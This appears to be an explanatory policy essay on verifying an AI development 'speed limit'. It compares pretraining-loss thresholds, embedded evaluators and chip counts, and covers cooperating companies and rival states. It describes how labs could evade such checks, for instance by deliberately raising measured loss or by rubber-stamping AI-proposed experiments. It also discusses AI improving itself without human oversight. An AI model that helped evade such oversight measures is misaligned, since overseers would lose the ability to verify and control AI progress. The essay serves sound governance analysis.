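Labs' losses per token aren't directly comparable because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one lab's model splits a document into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, while another's splits it into 1,800 and has a loss of 0.65. Both have a total loss of 1,170, so they predict the document equally well, even though the second has a much lower loss per token. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral organisation could easily produce a shared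 test.

A more serious problem is that a lab can improve its models without lowering their pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models might already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. These AI researchers could probably build even better AI without breaking the limit.

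Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that labs would turn to reinforcement learning instead, which can create its own problems in controlling AI. Labs could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Kaplan thinks a complete pacing system would have to make up for such weaknesses, and wants it to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

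If labs keep finding better methods that they aren't allowed to use, their models could improve suddenly when the limit ends or somebody breaks it. A rival could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, which would again require somebody to check what researchers are doing.

A dishonest lab could also raise its model's loss on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. Any auditor would notice that, but subtler tricks, such as training on a different objective or adding data that worsens the score, might be hard to distinguish from honest research. To catch these, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps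 retrain the model.

Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it. Pachocki doesn't name a third party. Companies in the same country could probably agree on an auditor, but two rival states might not, and either state could keep its best model secret.

### Measuring automation directly

A state worried about fully automated research could also ask how much of the work people still do. Anthropic has proposed measuring this, along with human oversight and the use of computing power. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. The same essay proposes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

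Embedded evaluators could find out whether an AI system can start a large training run without a person's approval, or how many of last month's experiments a person chose. They could check the official answers against what they saw every day. These questions are about events that happened, so the evaluators wouldn't have to imagine the lab without AI. They are also closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter, since an intelligence recursion depends on people being absent, not on a particular speed.

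The answers could still be ambiguous. If AI proposes 100 experiments and a researcher approves ten after a quick look, it is hard to tell who is leading the research. A lab could even employ people to approve everything. Evaluators would have to check how often people rejected the AI's proposals and whether they understood what they were approving.

### Companies and rival states

All of these measures work better between companies that want an agreement to succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves within two weeks of each other, although Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Companies also operate under laws that can punish false statements. Larsen and Dean want companies to include compute figures in their financial disclosures, partly because executives who could be liable for mistakes would check the numbers more carefully.

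Mistakes are also less serious for companies. If a lab wrongly concludes that its multiplier is above 2, it may do some unnecessary safety work or delay a model by a few months. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable when a threshold is used for this purpose, but not when it is used to decide on sabotage.

| Measure | Between cooperating companies | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup multiplier | A useful early warning if they publish a range | Too uncertain, and too easy to manipulate |
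| Number and location of chips | Companies can report it | Inspectors could check large, declared sites |
| How labs use their chips | Auditors could check detailed logs | Requires access to secret code, or an AI inspector that both sides trust |
| Pretraining loss | Practical with a shared test and an auditor | A state could hide a model or raise its loss |
| How much research AI leads | Embedded evaluators could judge it | Requires foreign evaluators inside the lab |

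Rival states would therefore do better to start by limiting chips than by limiting a speedup multiplier. A chip limit would be cruder and would miss improvements in algorithms, but inspectors could at least agree on what they were counting. States could still use estimates of a rival's speedup to decide when to ask for more information.

Companies could help by testing the harder measures first. If auditors showed they could check the logs of several competing labs without leaking secrets, governments could negotiate over a tested method rather than a theoretical proposal. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It adds that developers would first have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides.
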